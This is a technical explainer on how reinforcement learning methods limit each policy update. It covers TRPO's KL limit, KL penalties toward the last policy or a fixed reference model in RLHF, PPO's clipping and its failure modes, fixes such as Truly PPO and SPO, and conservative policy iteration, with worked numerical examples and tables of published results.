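Schulman and colleagues set the KL limit δ to 0.01 in every experiment. Their main tests used a simulated swimmer, a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker, with five runs per method. TRPO learned all three gaits from scratch using simple rewards, which was new in 2015. They also tested the natural gradient with a fixed penalty coefficient instead of the limit, searching for the best step size in factors of three. This method did well on the swimmer and on balancing a pole, but it never produced a hopping or walking gait that moved forward.

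Suppose each update shifts the Gaussian policy's mean by the Δ that maximises gΔ minus β times the KL divergence. The mean then moves by gσ²/β, and the divergence of that step is g²σ²/(2β²). If the gradient becomes ten times as large, perhaps because the hopper has begun to move and earn more, the same β gives a step with 100 times the divergence. For any single update, some β gives the same step as the limit δ, but that β changes from update to update, so a value that is safe at one stage of training can be too weak or too strong at another.

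The better of TRPO's two variants beat deep Q-learning, the best-known method of the time, on four of seven Atari games. It lost on all seven to a method that learned from a planning program, though only narrowly in Pong. Schulman and colleagues ran each game once, so differences of this size may partly reflect chance.

### The penalty and its exact solution

A penalty has one big theoretical convenience: the best new policy has a simple formula. In each state, suppose the new policy π′ maximises

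Σ over actions of π′(a) A(a) − β × KL(π′ ‖ π)

where KL(π′ ‖ π) averages the log ratio under the new policy. The probabilities must sum to 1. At the maximum, A(a) − β log(π′(a)/π(a)) therefore has the same value for every action, because otherwise moving a little probability from one action to another would raise the total. Rearranging gives the solution, which *Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Policies for Combinatorial Action Spaces* (2025) states in this form:

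π′(a) = π(a) × exp(A(a)/β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose a policy gives three actions probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their advantages are −0.4, 0 and 1.

| | First action | Second action | Third action | Gain in average advantage | KL(new ‖ old) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old policy | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| β = 10 | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.029 | 0.0015 |
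| β = 4 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.075 | 0.0096 |
| β = 1 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Lowering β from 10 to 1 multiplies the gain by 12 and the divergence by about 125. In this example, a β of 4 gives a divergence that matches TRPO's usual limit of 0.01, but if every advantage were ten times as large, β would have to be 40 to give the same policy. An action with a probability of exactly zero keeps that probability whatever its advantage.

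The formula adds A(a)/β, plus a constant shared by all actions, to the log-probability of each action. *On the Convergence Rates of Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) notes that this is the natural gradient step for a policy with one number per action. It is also a case of *mirror descent*, which repeatedly maximises a linear approximation of the objective minus a penalty for moving away from the current point. When the problem is small enough to store every probability in a table, mirror descent provably approaches the best policy, with an error that shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of updates.

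A neural network can't set the probabilities in each state separately, so it can only approximate the formula. In *Mirror Descent Policy Optimization*, Tomar, Shani and colleagues (2020) take several gradient steps on the penalised objective for each batch. One step is not enough because the KL divergence has zero slope at the old policy, so the first step is the ordinary policy gradient and the penalty has no effect until the second. They also strengthen the penalty as training goes on. On simulated control tasks, their method did as well as TRPO or better, and they conclude that a hard limit is not necessary. The poor result for a fixed penalty in 2015 is consistent with this, since that method took a single approximate step per batch and never changed its coefficient. PPO also has a penalised variant, which adjusts β after each batch to keep the divergence near a target.

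*Target Policy Optimization* (Kaddour, 2026) applies the formula more directly to language models. The model writes a group of answers to each prompt, and each answer receives a score. The method rescales the scores to a standard spread, which removes most of the need to tune β. It then multiplies the old probability of each answer by the exponential of its rescaled score and trains the network to match the result. In one test, a small network had to reverse a ten-token sequence and earned a reward only for a perfect answer. Its error rate was 7.4%. When Kaddour left the old probabilities out of the target, so that nothing held the new policy near the old one, the error rate exceeded 99%.

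### Which way round the divergence goes

For small updates, the choice between KL(old ‖ new) and KL(new ‖ old) hardly matters, because both have the same quadratic approximation. In the table above, the β = 4 update has a divergence of 0.0096 in one direction and 0.0092 in the other. *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2020) finds that PPO with a KL penalty in either direction is approximately equivalent to the natural gradient.

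The two directions of KL divergence can differ substantially when probabilities change by large factors. In the earlier example, raising a rare action's probability from 0.0001 to 0.01 gives a KL(old ‖ new) of 0.0095 and a KL(new ‖ old) of 0.036. Cutting an action's probability from 0.01 to 0.0001 swaps the two values. A limit on KL(old ‖ new) therefore restricts an update more when it nearly eliminates an action the old policy took, while the same limit on KL(new ‖ old) restricts it more when it makes a rare action much more likely.

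| Method | Divergence | Measured from |
|---|---|---|
| TRPO | KL(old ‖ new) | Last policy |
| PPO with a KL penalty | KL(old ‖ new) | Last policy |
| Mirror descent policy optimization | KL(new ‖ old) | Last policy |
| Target policy optimization | KL(target ‖ old) | Last policy |
| Penalty in training from human feedback | KL(new ‖ reference) | Fixed starting model |

Spinning Up puts the new policy first in the KL divergence that TRPO constrains, while the original paper puts the old policy first. The difference is minor at δ = 0.01.

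### The last policy and the starting model

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which one they would prefer, and a language model then trains on the reward model's scores. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual objective as the average score minus β times KL(new ‖ reference). The reference is normally the model that this stage of training starts from, and it stays fixed. The formula looks like the penalties above, but measuring KL divergence from a fixed model instead of the last policy changes where training ends up.

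The table shows the probability of the best action for the same three actions, with fixed rewards of −0.4, 0 and 1, assuming every update solves its penalised problem exactly with β = 10.

| Updates | Penalty measured from the last policy | Penalty measured from the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 0.9999 | 0.22 |

When the KL penalty is measured from the last policy, the exp(reward/β) factors from successive updates multiply, so ten updates at β = 10 produce the same policy as one update at β = 1. The penalty slows the approach to the best policy but doesn't change which policy is best. If the reference is instead fixed at the starting model, the policy stops changing once its probabilities are proportional to the starting model's probabilities times exp(reward/β). *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this optimum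 as the reference policy tilted toward high-reward answers.

One update can include both penalties. With step size η, reference penalty β and estimated action values Q, *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) derives

new policy ∝ reference^(βη) × last policy^(1 − βη) × exp(ηQ)

In a problem with a single state, the updates converge to a policy proportional to reference × exp(Q/β), which can be found by setting the new policy equal to the last one. The step size η affects only the speed of convergence, since each update closes a fraction βη of the remaining gap in log-probabilities. With β = 1 and η = 0.1, each update closes a tenth of the gap, and the three-action policy converges to probabilities of 0.28, 0.25 and 0.46.

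A limit on each update also does little to limit the total distance a policy moves. For a Gaussian policy of fixed width, an update with a KL divergence of 0.01 moves the mean by 0.14 standard deviations. A hundred such updates in the same direction move it by 14.1 standard deviations, which gives a divergence from the starting policy of 14.1²/2, or about 100. The total divergence grows with the square of the number of such updates because the distances add up and the divergence is proportional to the distance squared. If each update moved the mean left or right at random instead, the expected total divergence would be 1. TRPO's limit therefore allows a policy that keeps improving to become very different from the starting policy. A robot learning to walk from scratch needs this, but it may be a problem for a language model that can already write fluently.

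### Keeping or dropping the starting-model penalty

The penalty is meant to keep the policy from exploiting errors in a learned reward. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that the penalty limits the damage without fixing the reward. When the reward comes from checking a mathematical answer, there is less to exploit, and the same paper points to two large training efforts from 2025 that left the penalty out. One team argued that a large divergence from the starting model is acceptable if it produces better reasoning.

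Direct comparisons mostly find that the penalty reduces reward somewhat. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, trained two models of 7 and 8 billion weights on competition mathematics with β between 0.05 and 1, and smaller values gave higher scores. *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) reports only a small difference for a model with 1.7 billion weights. Dropping the penalty from GRPO, a variant of PPO that scores each answer against others to the same prompt, slightly raised accuracy and made answers longer. In *CARE-RFT* (2026), training without the penalty improved mathematics performance more, but training with it better preserved factual accuracy and calibration (how well the model's confidence matches how often it is right). The penalty grows without limit as the reference's probability for a token approaches zero, so it discourages the unusual steps that new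 reasoning may require.

Part of the penalty's drawback may come from how the code estimates it. The exact divergence over whole answers takes too much computation, so programs estimate it from the sampled tokens. The simplest estimate is the log of the new probability over the reference probability. A popular, less noisy one is r − 1 − log r, where r is the reference probability divided by the new one. Both are correct on average, but their gradients can be wrong. GRPO adds the less noisy estimate directly to the training loss, and Shah and colleagues show that its gradient is that of KL(reference ‖ new) at each token, which has the two policies in the opposite order from the formula. Subtracting the simple estimate from the reward gives the right gradient. For one model at β = 0.05, this scored 6% higher than GRPO's version on mathematics and 19% higher on college science questions outside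 the training subject. Subtracting the less noisy estimate from the reward made training collapse partly or completely at every β they tried.

Shah and colleagues also tested asynchronous training, where the model writing the answers lags 5, 10 or 20 updates behind the model being trained. Runs became unstable without a penalty, but stayed stable with a correctly placed penalty at β = 0.005. So the starting-model penalty can also help with stale data, which is usually handled with a last-policy limit.

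Some projects keep the KL penalty as a precaution. *ReviewGuard* (2026), which trains a model to review scientific papers, uses a coefficient of 0.1 to avoid over-optimization. *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), a model for catalytic materials, uses a penalty to keep its language from deteriorating and its formats from drifting. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a model with a trillion weights to reason. In the first stage, they used a coefficient of 0.0001 and replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps. They removed the penalty for the second stage because they judged that the model had a strong starting point and that the constraint would hold back exploration. When they left the penalty out of the first stage for a model with 104 billion weights, the reward eventually crashed.

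Replacing the reference at intervals is a compromise between the two kinds of penalty. Each period works like one much longer update measured from the last policy, so the reference no longer determines where training ends. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares two schedules for training a small model to summarise text. One resets the reference every 200 steps, and the other keeps the original reference and reduces β to β/2, β/3 and so on. In theory, both schedules have the same best policy at each stage, as the three-action example suggests, but the resets worked better. The paper's explanation is that each reset keeps the policy near answers on which the reward model has already proved reliable, whereas a weaker penalty from the original model lets the policy move anywhere within a wider range.

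## Does PPO's clipping keep the new policy close to the old one?

PPO's clipping removes the incentive to push an action's probability ratio past a set limit, but it does not bound how far the policy moves. In well-tuned runs it usually keeps the average change small, though individual ratios often end up far outside the clipping range.

### The clipped objective

For a sampled action with probability ratio r and estimated advantage A, the surrogate objective contains the term r × A. Schulman and colleagues replaced it with

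min( r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

and averaged over the batch. The clip function returns r if it lies inside the interval and the nearer end of the interval if it doesn't. With ε = 0.2, the best of the three values they tried, the interval runs from 0.8 to 1.2.

| | Ratio below 0.8 | Ratio from 0.8 to 1.2 | Ratio above 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good action (A > 0) | Gradient raises the ratio | Gradient raises the ratio | No gradient |
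| Bad action (A < 0) | No gradient | Gradient lowers the ratio | Gradient lowers the ratio |

A sample's gradient vanishes only when its ratio has already moved at least 20% in the direction its advantage favours. In the other two corners of the table, the ratio has moved the wrong way, for instance because other samples' gradients made a good action less likely. The minimum is then r × A, so the sample's own gradient still pushes the ratio back.

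Without the minimum, the objective would be flat on both sides of the interval and would not correct a ratio that had moved in the wrong direction. *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2019) reports that training without the minimum failed on all six of its simulated control tasks. The minimum also ensures that the clipped objective never exceeds the surrogate, which is why Schulman and colleagues call the clipped objective pessimistic. But it is a lower bound on the surrogate, not on the true return, so it doesn't have the improvement guarantees that come with the KL bounds.

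If every action's ratio did stay between 0.8 and 1.2, the new policy would be close to the old one, with a total variation distance of at most 0.1 and a KL divergence of at most about 0.02. *Bounded Ratio Reinforcement Learning* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) derives the best policy under such a limit. When the actions split into two halves of equal probability, this policy multiplies the probability of the better half by 1 + ε and that of the worse half by 1 − ε. For the delivery robot's original policy, this gives the short corridor 0.6, the long one 0.24 and the dead end 0.16, and raises the average return from 4.4 to 5.12. The paper also shows that PPO's objective pushes each sampled ratio towards roughly this target. Once a ratio passes the target, that sample's term in the objective is flat, so it doesn't pull the ratio back.

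### How a clipped ratio keeps moving

A clipped sample contributes no gradient, but the optimizer follows the average gradient of the batch. Tomar and colleagues point out that the policy therefore keeps changing while some of its probability ratios are outside the clipping range.

Wang and colleagues proved that a sample's ratio can move further out of range even after the sample is clipped. A small step along the batch gradient changes the ratio by roughly the step size times the inner product of the batch gradient and the ratio's own gradient. If this inner product has the same sign as the advantage, the clipped sample's ratio moves further out, however far out it already is. In a million samples from their benchmark tasks, this condition held 25% to 45% of the time, depending on the task. It is common because similar samples have similar gradients. Momentum adds to the movement, since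 many optimizers carry part of each past gradient into later steps, including gradients from before the sample was clipped.

Two samples are enough to show the effect. Suppose a Gaussian policy with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 produced the actions 2 and 0.5 in nearly identical states, each with an advantage of 1, and that training can change only the mean. Raising the mean makes both actions more likely. At a mean of 0.093, the ratio of the first action reaches 1.2 and its gradient vanishes. The ratio of the second action never reaches 1.2, because it peaks at 1.13 when the mean is 0.5. Its gradient keeps raising the mean until it reaches 0.5, where the first action's ratio is 2.4 and the KL divergence is 0.125, more than twelve times TRPO's usual limit of 0.01. Clipping still reduced the change a lot, since without it the two samples would have moved the mean to 1.92, with a divergence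 of 1.84.

Clipping also does not limit the first step on each batch. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) note in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* that every ratio starts at 1, so the first step on the clipped objective is identical to a step on the unclipped one. Clipping therefore has no effect when there is only one update per batch. The length of the first step depends on the learning rate and on how steep the objective is. If the step moves ratios past the edge of the clipping range, the clipped samples provide no gradient to bring them back.

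### A ratio in range, a policy far away

Clipping applies only to the probability ratio of the action that the old policy sampled. Wang and colleagues' second proof shows that this ratio can stay inside the clipping range while the KL divergence between the old and new policies at the same state is infinite.

With three or more actions, the policy can change a lot while the sampled action's ratio stays the same. Suppose the robot took the short corridor and the new policy keeps that action's probability at 0.5, so the ratio is exactly 1. This sample's term doesn't prevent the long corridor's probability from falling from 0.3 to 0.001 and the dead end's from rising to 0.499. The average return would then drop from 4.4 to 2.0, and the divergence would be 1.5. As the long corridor's probability approaches zero, the divergence grows without limit.

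A Gaussian policy has a similar loophole. Suppose the old policy has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the sampled action is 1. A new policy with mean about 0.76 and standard deviation 0.1 has a peak density ten times as high, but the sampled action is far enough from the peak that its density is unchanged. The ratio is again 1, yet the KL divergence from the old policy to the new one is about 76. Shrinking the standard deviation further, while moving the mean to keep the ratio at 1, makes the divergence arbitrarily large.

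In *Simple Policy Optimization*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) object that this is an extreme case involving a single data point. In a large batch, other samples cover the rest of the distribution, and the average of |r − 1| estimates twice the total variation distance. The objection is fair when the same state recurs often. In continuous control, a state rarely comes up twice, so a batch usually holds one action per state, and only samples from similar states constrain the rest of the distribution. The objection also depends on the ratios in the batch staying in range.

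### What the ratios do in practice

In Wang and colleagues' runs with the usual clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2, the largest ratio exceeded 4 on nearly every task. On Hopper, Walker2d and Reacher (an arm that moves its tip to a target), over 30% of the ratios were outside this range at the end of an update cycle. The largest KL divergence across sampled states also grew during training.

Sun, Kurin and colleagues (2022), in *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO*, found the same on Ant, a four-legged robot. With ε = 0.1, the setting that earned the most reward, and a learning rate that fell to zero during training, the ratios still ranged from about 0.007 to about 4.5. More passes through each batch made the ratios grow without bound.

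PPO controls the average change much better. Engstrom and colleagues tested it on Humanoid, a simulated human body, and found that its largest ratios consistently fell outside the clipping range, while its mean KL divergence stayed well controlled relative to 0.07, the limit they had tuned for TRPO. TRPO's largest ratios were also out of range. So in a well-tuned run, clipping can limit the average change roughly as TRPO does, without limiting the change in any one state. Engstrom and colleagues also ran PPO with and without the extra features in its standard code. With them, the mean divergence peaked halfway through training and then fell. Without them, it kept rising, although the clipped objective was the same.

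Even when the average divergence is small, a step that raises the surrogate may not raise the true reward. *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) compared the two along the steps that TRPO and PPO took. They roughly agreed early in training, but later, steps that raised the surrogate often lowered the reward. Using far more samples than usual largely fixed this for TRPO but not for PPO, whose steps still lowered the reward. The agents kept improving overall, so the mismatch is a weakness but didn't prevent learning.

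### Rollback and a KL trigger

Wang and colleagues proposed two repairs, one for each of their proofs. The first is a *rollback*. When a ratio leaves the range in the favoured direction, the objective slopes back down instead of going flat, so the sample's gradient pulls the ratio back. They set the steepness of this slope, α, to 0.3 on most tasks. In the two-sample example, the pull at α = 0.3 is stronger than the outward push from the second action, so the mean stays at about 0.093. On Humanoid they used α = 0.02, which would be too weak to hold the mean in the two-sample example. In theory, the ratios are certain to stay in range only as α goes to infinity.

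The second repair changes what triggers the clipping. A sample loses its gradient when the KL divergence in its state exceeds a limit δ, whatever its ratio. Because the divergence covers every action, this closes the loophole of the unsampled actions. But a sample without a gradient can still drift, so Wang and colleagues combined the two ideas in a method they call Truly PPO. Its term for each sample is

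r × A − α × KL(old ‖ new), if the divergence in that state is at least δ and the ratio has moved in the favoured direction

and r × A (minus a constant) otherwise. This is a KL penalty that switches on only outside the trust region. They set δ to 0.03 on most tasks and α to 5.

Wang and colleagues prove that a version of Truly PPO never lowers the return, but that version uses the largest divergence over all states and sets α equal to the very large coefficient C from TRPO's bound. The proof therefore gives little support to a method with α = 5, and the evidence for that method comes from experiments. The table shows how many thousands of time steps each method needed to reach a fixed reward, with ten runs per method.

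| Task | PPO | With rollback | With KL trigger | Truly PPO | TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 454 | 337 | 362 | 244 | 350 |
| Hopper | 267 | 240 | 198 | 166 | 185 |
| Swimmer | 564 | 374 | 276 | 411 | 331 |
| HalfCheetah | 148 | 152 | 128 | 133 | not reached |
| Reacher | 178 | 203 | 157 | 183 | 70 |
| Humanoid | 7,241 | 5,059 | 5,373 | 5,920 | 6,498 |

Truly PPO needed 46% fewer steps than PPO on Walker2d and 38% fewer on Hopper. Its average reward late in training was also about 25% higher on Walker2d and 15% higher on Hopper. On Reacher, the simplest task, it showed no gain. Wang and colleagues compared no clipping, loose clipping, normal clipping and rollback, which constrain the policy progressively more tightly, and found that reward generally rose as the constraint tightened. Tighter control sped up learning here, likely because some of clipped PPO's updates moved the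 policy beyond the region where its surrogate could be trusted.

The pattern has exceptions. Rollback alone slowed PPO slightly on Reacher and HalfCheetah, and on Swimmer the KL trigger did better without rollback than with it. TRPO, which enforces the firmest limit, reached the threshold sooner than PPO on five tasks, but it never reached it on HalfCheetah and ended far behind on Humanoid. Part of the gain may instead come from exploration. Policies trained with the KL trigger stayed more random, and so explored more, because a ratio limit allows only tiny absolute changes in the probability of actions that the old policy rarely took. That bias matters more for language models, which have many rare tokens.

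### Clipping or implementation details?

According to Wang and colleagues, Ilyas and colleagues concluded in 2018 that PPO's performance depends heavily on optimization tricks and not on clipping. Engstrom and colleagues make that case most fully. They list nine features of PPO's standard code that the original PPO paper barely mentions or leaves out, including rescaled rewards, normalised observations, special initial weights and a learning rate that shrinks during training. They ran PPO and TRPO with and without such features, and PPO with the features but without clipping. Each average reward below comes from at least 80 agents.

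| | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with code features | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without code features | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with code features | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO without code features | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| PPO with code features, no clipping | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |

Adding the features usually changed the reward more than switching between PPO and TRPO did. PPO with the features but no clipping beat PPO with clipping but no features on all three tasks. It matched full PPO on Humanoid and came within 6% of it on Hopper and 13% on Walker2d.

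Wang and colleagues had run the opposite test, keeping the code features and either removing the clipping or widening its range from 0.2 to 0.6. Both changes made training fail on every task, with large swings in reward, and at 0.6 the largest KL divergence reached 40. They concluded that clipping is necessary even though it does not strictly limit how far the policy moves.

Differences in experimental settings explain much of the disagreement. Engstrom and colleagues searched for the best learning rate for each method. For the policy network, the best rate for PPO without clipping was 5.5 times lower than full PPO's on Walker2d, 5 times lower on Hopper and 7.5 times lower on Humanoid. They used Adam, an optimizer that rescales gradients so that each weight moves by roughly the learning rate at every update, whatever the size of the gradient. A lower rate therefore shortens the distance the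 policy can move on one batch. Wang and colleagues give 0.0003 as the learning rate for their control tasks. If their runs without clipping used it too, those runs took steps 4 to 15 times as long as the ones that worked for Engstrom and colleagues. On this reading, PPO can work without clipping but still needs some limit on movement, which short steps can provide.

Sun and colleagues' experiments support this. They removed clipping and measured the average of |r − 1| after each pass through a batch, moving on to new data once it exceeded 0.25, which corresponds to a total variation distance of about 0.125. Over five runs per task, this method beat clipped PPO by a wide margin on Ant, Humanoid, Walker2d and a humanoid stand-up task. Adding an early stop based on KL divergence to clipped PPO also improved its results on four tasks. The new method's performance depended a good deal on the threshold,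 and it no longer beat PPO on Ant when both methods ran with ten parallel workers.

Two convergence analyses of PPO with clipping also rely on a KL limit or penalty, rather than on clipping, to keep the new policy close to the old one. *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026) assumes a limit on the KL divergence after every inner step and uses it to show that few samples will be clipped. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) proves that a clipped variant of PPO converges, but a KL penalty in its proof keeps the ratios small enough that clipping never takes effect.

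### Simple Policy Optimization

Xie and colleagues trace PPO's runaway ratios to the flat part of its objective. Clipped samples drop out of the gradient, the remaining samples go on moving the shared weights, and the clipped ones have no way to counteract this. Their method, *Simple Policy Optimization* (SPO), removes the flat part by replacing the clipped term with a smooth curve:

r × A − (|A| / 2ε) × (r − 1)²

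The slope of this curve with respect to r is A − |A| (r − 1)/ε. It is zero at r = 1 + ε for a good action and at r = 1 − ε for a bad one, the same points where PPO's clipping begins. Beyond those points, PPO's slope stays at zero, while SPO's changes sign.

Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL*, express such methods as weights on each sample's ordinary gradient. A weight of 1 leaves the gradient unchanged, and a negative weight reverses it. For a good action and ε = 0.2, the weights are as follows.

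| Ratio | PPO | PPO with rollback (α = 0.3) | SPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1.3 | 0 | −0.3 | −0.5 |
| 2.4 | 0 | −0.3 | −6 |

SPO's pull grows with the distance, while the rollback's stays constant. In the two-sample example, SPO settles at a mean of 0.105, where the first action's ratio is 1.23 and the KL divergence is 0.0055. With clipping, the mean reached 0.5. SPO still overshoots slightly because its quadratic term doesn't set a hard limit, and the second action's gradient keeps pushing the mean outward until the first action's pull balances it.

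Xie and colleagues compared PPO and SPO on six simulated control tasks, with five runs each, changing only the objective. They recorded the largest batch average of |r − 1| in each training run. With a three-layer policy network, PPO kept this figure below 0.23 on four tasks, but it passed 2,500 on the other two. With seven layers, it exceeded 100 on all six tasks, and PPO's reward fell on every one, in one case from 5,323 to 1,003. SPO's figure never passed 0.2 at either depth, and its reward rose with the deeper network on five of the six tasks. The true average of |r − 1| can't exceed 2, since it is twice the total variation distance between the policies. Batch averages in the hundreds probably mean that the new policy had concentrated its probability on the particular actions sampled in the batch.

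The results for three layers are less one-sided. PPO earned more reward than SPO on three tasks, all among the four where PPO's ratios had stayed under control. On those three, SPO moved the policy less than half as far as PPO by the same measure, so its tighter limit seems to have reduced reward where clipping was already working. Xie and colleagues also kept the learning rate the same when they deepened the networks, and Engstrom and colleagues' experience suggests that a lower rate might have kept some of PPO's runs from collapsing. The collapse at seven layers therefore shows that clipping does little when steps are too long, but not that PPO can't train deep networks.

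Ao and colleagues derive a similar fix from their formula for the best bounded policy. Their objective rises up to the target ratio and falls at the same rate beyond it, which is equivalent to a rollback with α = 1. They use the median advantage instead of the mean to decide whether a ratio should rise or fall. Across simulated robots, Atari games and language models, their method generally matched or beat PPO and GRPO. Its pull back toward the target stays equally strong however far a ratio strays, whereas SPO's pull has no upper limit. Yao and colleagues point out that SPO's pull can overwhelm the gradients of everything else in the batch when an action is very rare, because a tiny change in probability can make its ratio enormous.

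## Why would limiting each update slow learning?

A proximity constraint limits how far a policy can move on each batch of data, so a policy that starts far from a good one needs many batches to reach it. The theory behind these constraints requires steps far smaller than those used in practice. If an agent knew the exact advantage of every action in every state, it would do best with very large steps. The reason for a limit is therefore that advantage estimates can be wrong, and that networks can't change their choices in one state without affecting their choices in others.

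### The fewest updates a limit allows

Suppose a policy controls one joint of a simulated robot with a Gaussian of fixed width, and the best torque lies 10 standard deviations from the current mean. Under a KL limit of 0.01, each update can move the mean by at most 0.14 standard deviations. Reaching the best torque therefore takes at least 71 updates, even if every gradient points in the right direction. At 50,000 simulated steps per update, the smallest batch in the TRPO control experiments, that is more than 3.5 million steps.

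The number of updates needed grows with the inverse square root of the limit, so a limit of 0.0001 would require 708. It also grows as the policy narrows. If the standard deviation falls to a tenth of its old value, moving the same distance in torque takes ten times as many updates, which makes late corrections slow. A policy that can change its width can make the move in about 40 updates by widening first, moving quickly, and narrowing again near the target.

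### The step that the guarantee permits

A limit of 0.01 is already far looser than the theory recommends. TRPO's bound subtracts C times the largest KL divergence in any state from the surrogate objective, and C is 39,600 when γ = 0.99 and the largest advantage is 1. For small updates, the surrogate's gain is proportional to the size of the change in policy and the KL divergence to its square, so the gain is proportional to the square root of the divergence. Suppose the gain simply equals that square root. For a divergence of K, the guaranteed improvement is then

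√K − 39,600 × K

The guaranteed improvement is largest when √K = 1/(2 × 39,600), which gives a K of about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ and an improvement of about 0.000006. Such a step moves a Gaussian policy's mean by 0.000018 standard deviations. Moving the mean 10 standard deviations would take about 560,000 updates instead of 71.

The assumed gain is arbitrary, but a larger one wouldn't make the guarantee practical. With these settings, the surrogate can rise by at most about 141√K. Even if it rises that much, the step with the largest guaranteed improvement has a K of about 3 × 10⁻⁶, some 3,000 times below TRPO's limit. At K = 0.01, the penalty is 396, but the return can't fall by more than 100, so the bound gives no useful information about the updates that TRPO actually makes.

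Schulman and colleagues wrote that the penalty coefficient from their theory leads to "prohibitively small steps", and that in practice they found it hard to choose a smaller coefficient that worked reliably. They therefore replaced the penalty with a hard limit on the average divergence. They justified the longer steps by showing that the method worked on the tasks they tried. They could test a stricter limit, on the largest divergence in any state, only on the simple task of balancing a pole on a cart, where learning was somewhat slower than with the limit on the average.

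### Conservative policy iteration

Kakade and Langford's conservative policy iteration, the method from which TRPO's bound descends, shows the price of a guarantee in its plainest form. In each state, the *greedy* policy takes the action with the highest estimated advantage. Ordinary approximate policy iteration switches to the greedy policy outright, estimates its values and repeats. The conservative version mixes in only a little of it:

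new policy = (1 − α) × old policy + α × greedy policy

Let G be the greedy policy's average advantage over the states that the old policy visits, and ε its largest average advantage in any one state. The surrogate rises by αG/(1 − γ), and the penalty in the bound is 2εγα²/(1 − γ)². The guaranteed improvement is therefore largest at

α = (1 − γ)G / (4γε)

Since G can't exceed ε, α is at most about 0.0025 when γ = 0.99. At that maximum, the new policy follows the greedy choice about once in 400 steps, and it takes about 270 such updates to halve the original policy's share of the mixture.

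*Approximate Policy Iteration Schemes* (Scherrer, 2014) compares the benefits and drawbacks of this caution. The analysis assumes that each greedy step falls short of the best possible one by at most e, averaged over the states used for training. The methods differ in how much this error can hurt the final policy. The greedy method's guarantee contains a constant that covers every state that any sequence of policies could reach. If some sequence concentrates the agent in states that training rarely covers, the constant is huge or even infinite. The conservative method's constant involves only the states that the best policy visits, so its guarantee can be arbitrarily better than the greedy method's but never arbitrarily worse.

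| Method | States the guarantee depends on | Iterations grow with | Policies to store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Any that some sequence of policies could reach | log(1/e) | One |
| Conservative | Those the best policy visits | 1/e² | One per iteration |
| Policy search by dynamic programming | Those the best policy visits | log(1/e) | One per iteration |

The gap between log(1/e) and 1/e² iterations is exponential. Scherrer's *On the Performance Bounds of some Policy Search Dynamic Programming Algorithms* gives the constants needed to calculate it. With γ = 0.99, rewards between 0 and 1 and an error of 0.0005, the greedy method reaches its guarantee after about 1,220 iterations, while the conservative method stops after at most 2.9 trillion. The conservative method's final policy is then within 10 points of the best, on a scale where the largest possible return is 100, provided that the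 training states perfectly match the best policy's visits. These iteration counts are upper limits, and real runs can finish far sooner, but Scherrer's one trial of the original conservative algorithm, on a problem with only 100 states, took several million iterations to stop.

The third method in the table avoids the trade-off by following a schedule of policies. Each iteration learns one new greedy policy for the first step only, assuming the agent will then follow all the earlier policies, newest first. Each update is fully greedy but changes only one step of the schedule. The drawback is that the agent has to store every policy, which would mean about 1,220 in the example above. The conservative mixture also has to store every greedy policy it has absorbed. Scherrer also analyses a compromise that keeps only the latest few policies and loops through them.

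Experiments on about 800 small random problems, each with 50 to 200 states, suggest that most of the slowness comes from the theoretical choice of α. Scherrer deliberately added noise and a crude approximation to the greedy step. The plain greedy method varied most between runs and tended to end with the worst policies. Conservative mixing with α fixed at 0.1 did much better. A version that searched for a good α at each iteration did about as well as the fixed-α version and always converged in fewer than 20 iterations, usually fewer than 10. The schedule of policies gave the best results overall. The differences between methods were smaller in problems with more random transitions, where every policy visits much the same states.

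Ghavamzadeh and Lazaric are less favourable to caution in *Conservative and Greedy Approaches to Classification-Based Policy Iteration*. They find that the conservative method needs more iterations, and so more samples, than the greedy one to reach the same accuracy. It can also settle on a policy no better than the greedy method's, despite improving at every iteration. Both analyses find that caution slows learning, but they differ on how often its better guarantee leads to a better policy.

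All of these guarantees need accurate values for essentially every state and action. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration Beyond the Tabular Case* (Eshwar, Thoppe and colleagues, 2025) extends them to problems too large for that by changing the critic. At each iteration, the critic may only raise its estimates, and no estimate may exceed what the critic predicts from looking one step ahead. These two rules keep the estimates from exceeding the policy's true values. A greedy method and a conservative one can then share this critic. For the conservative one, Eshwar and colleagues prove a lower bound on the new policy's return at every step. They measure the bound from the critic's estimate because the old policy's true return is unknown. Under further assumptions, the distance from the best policy shrinks in proportion to one over the number of iterations, until it reaches a floor set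 by the critic's error.

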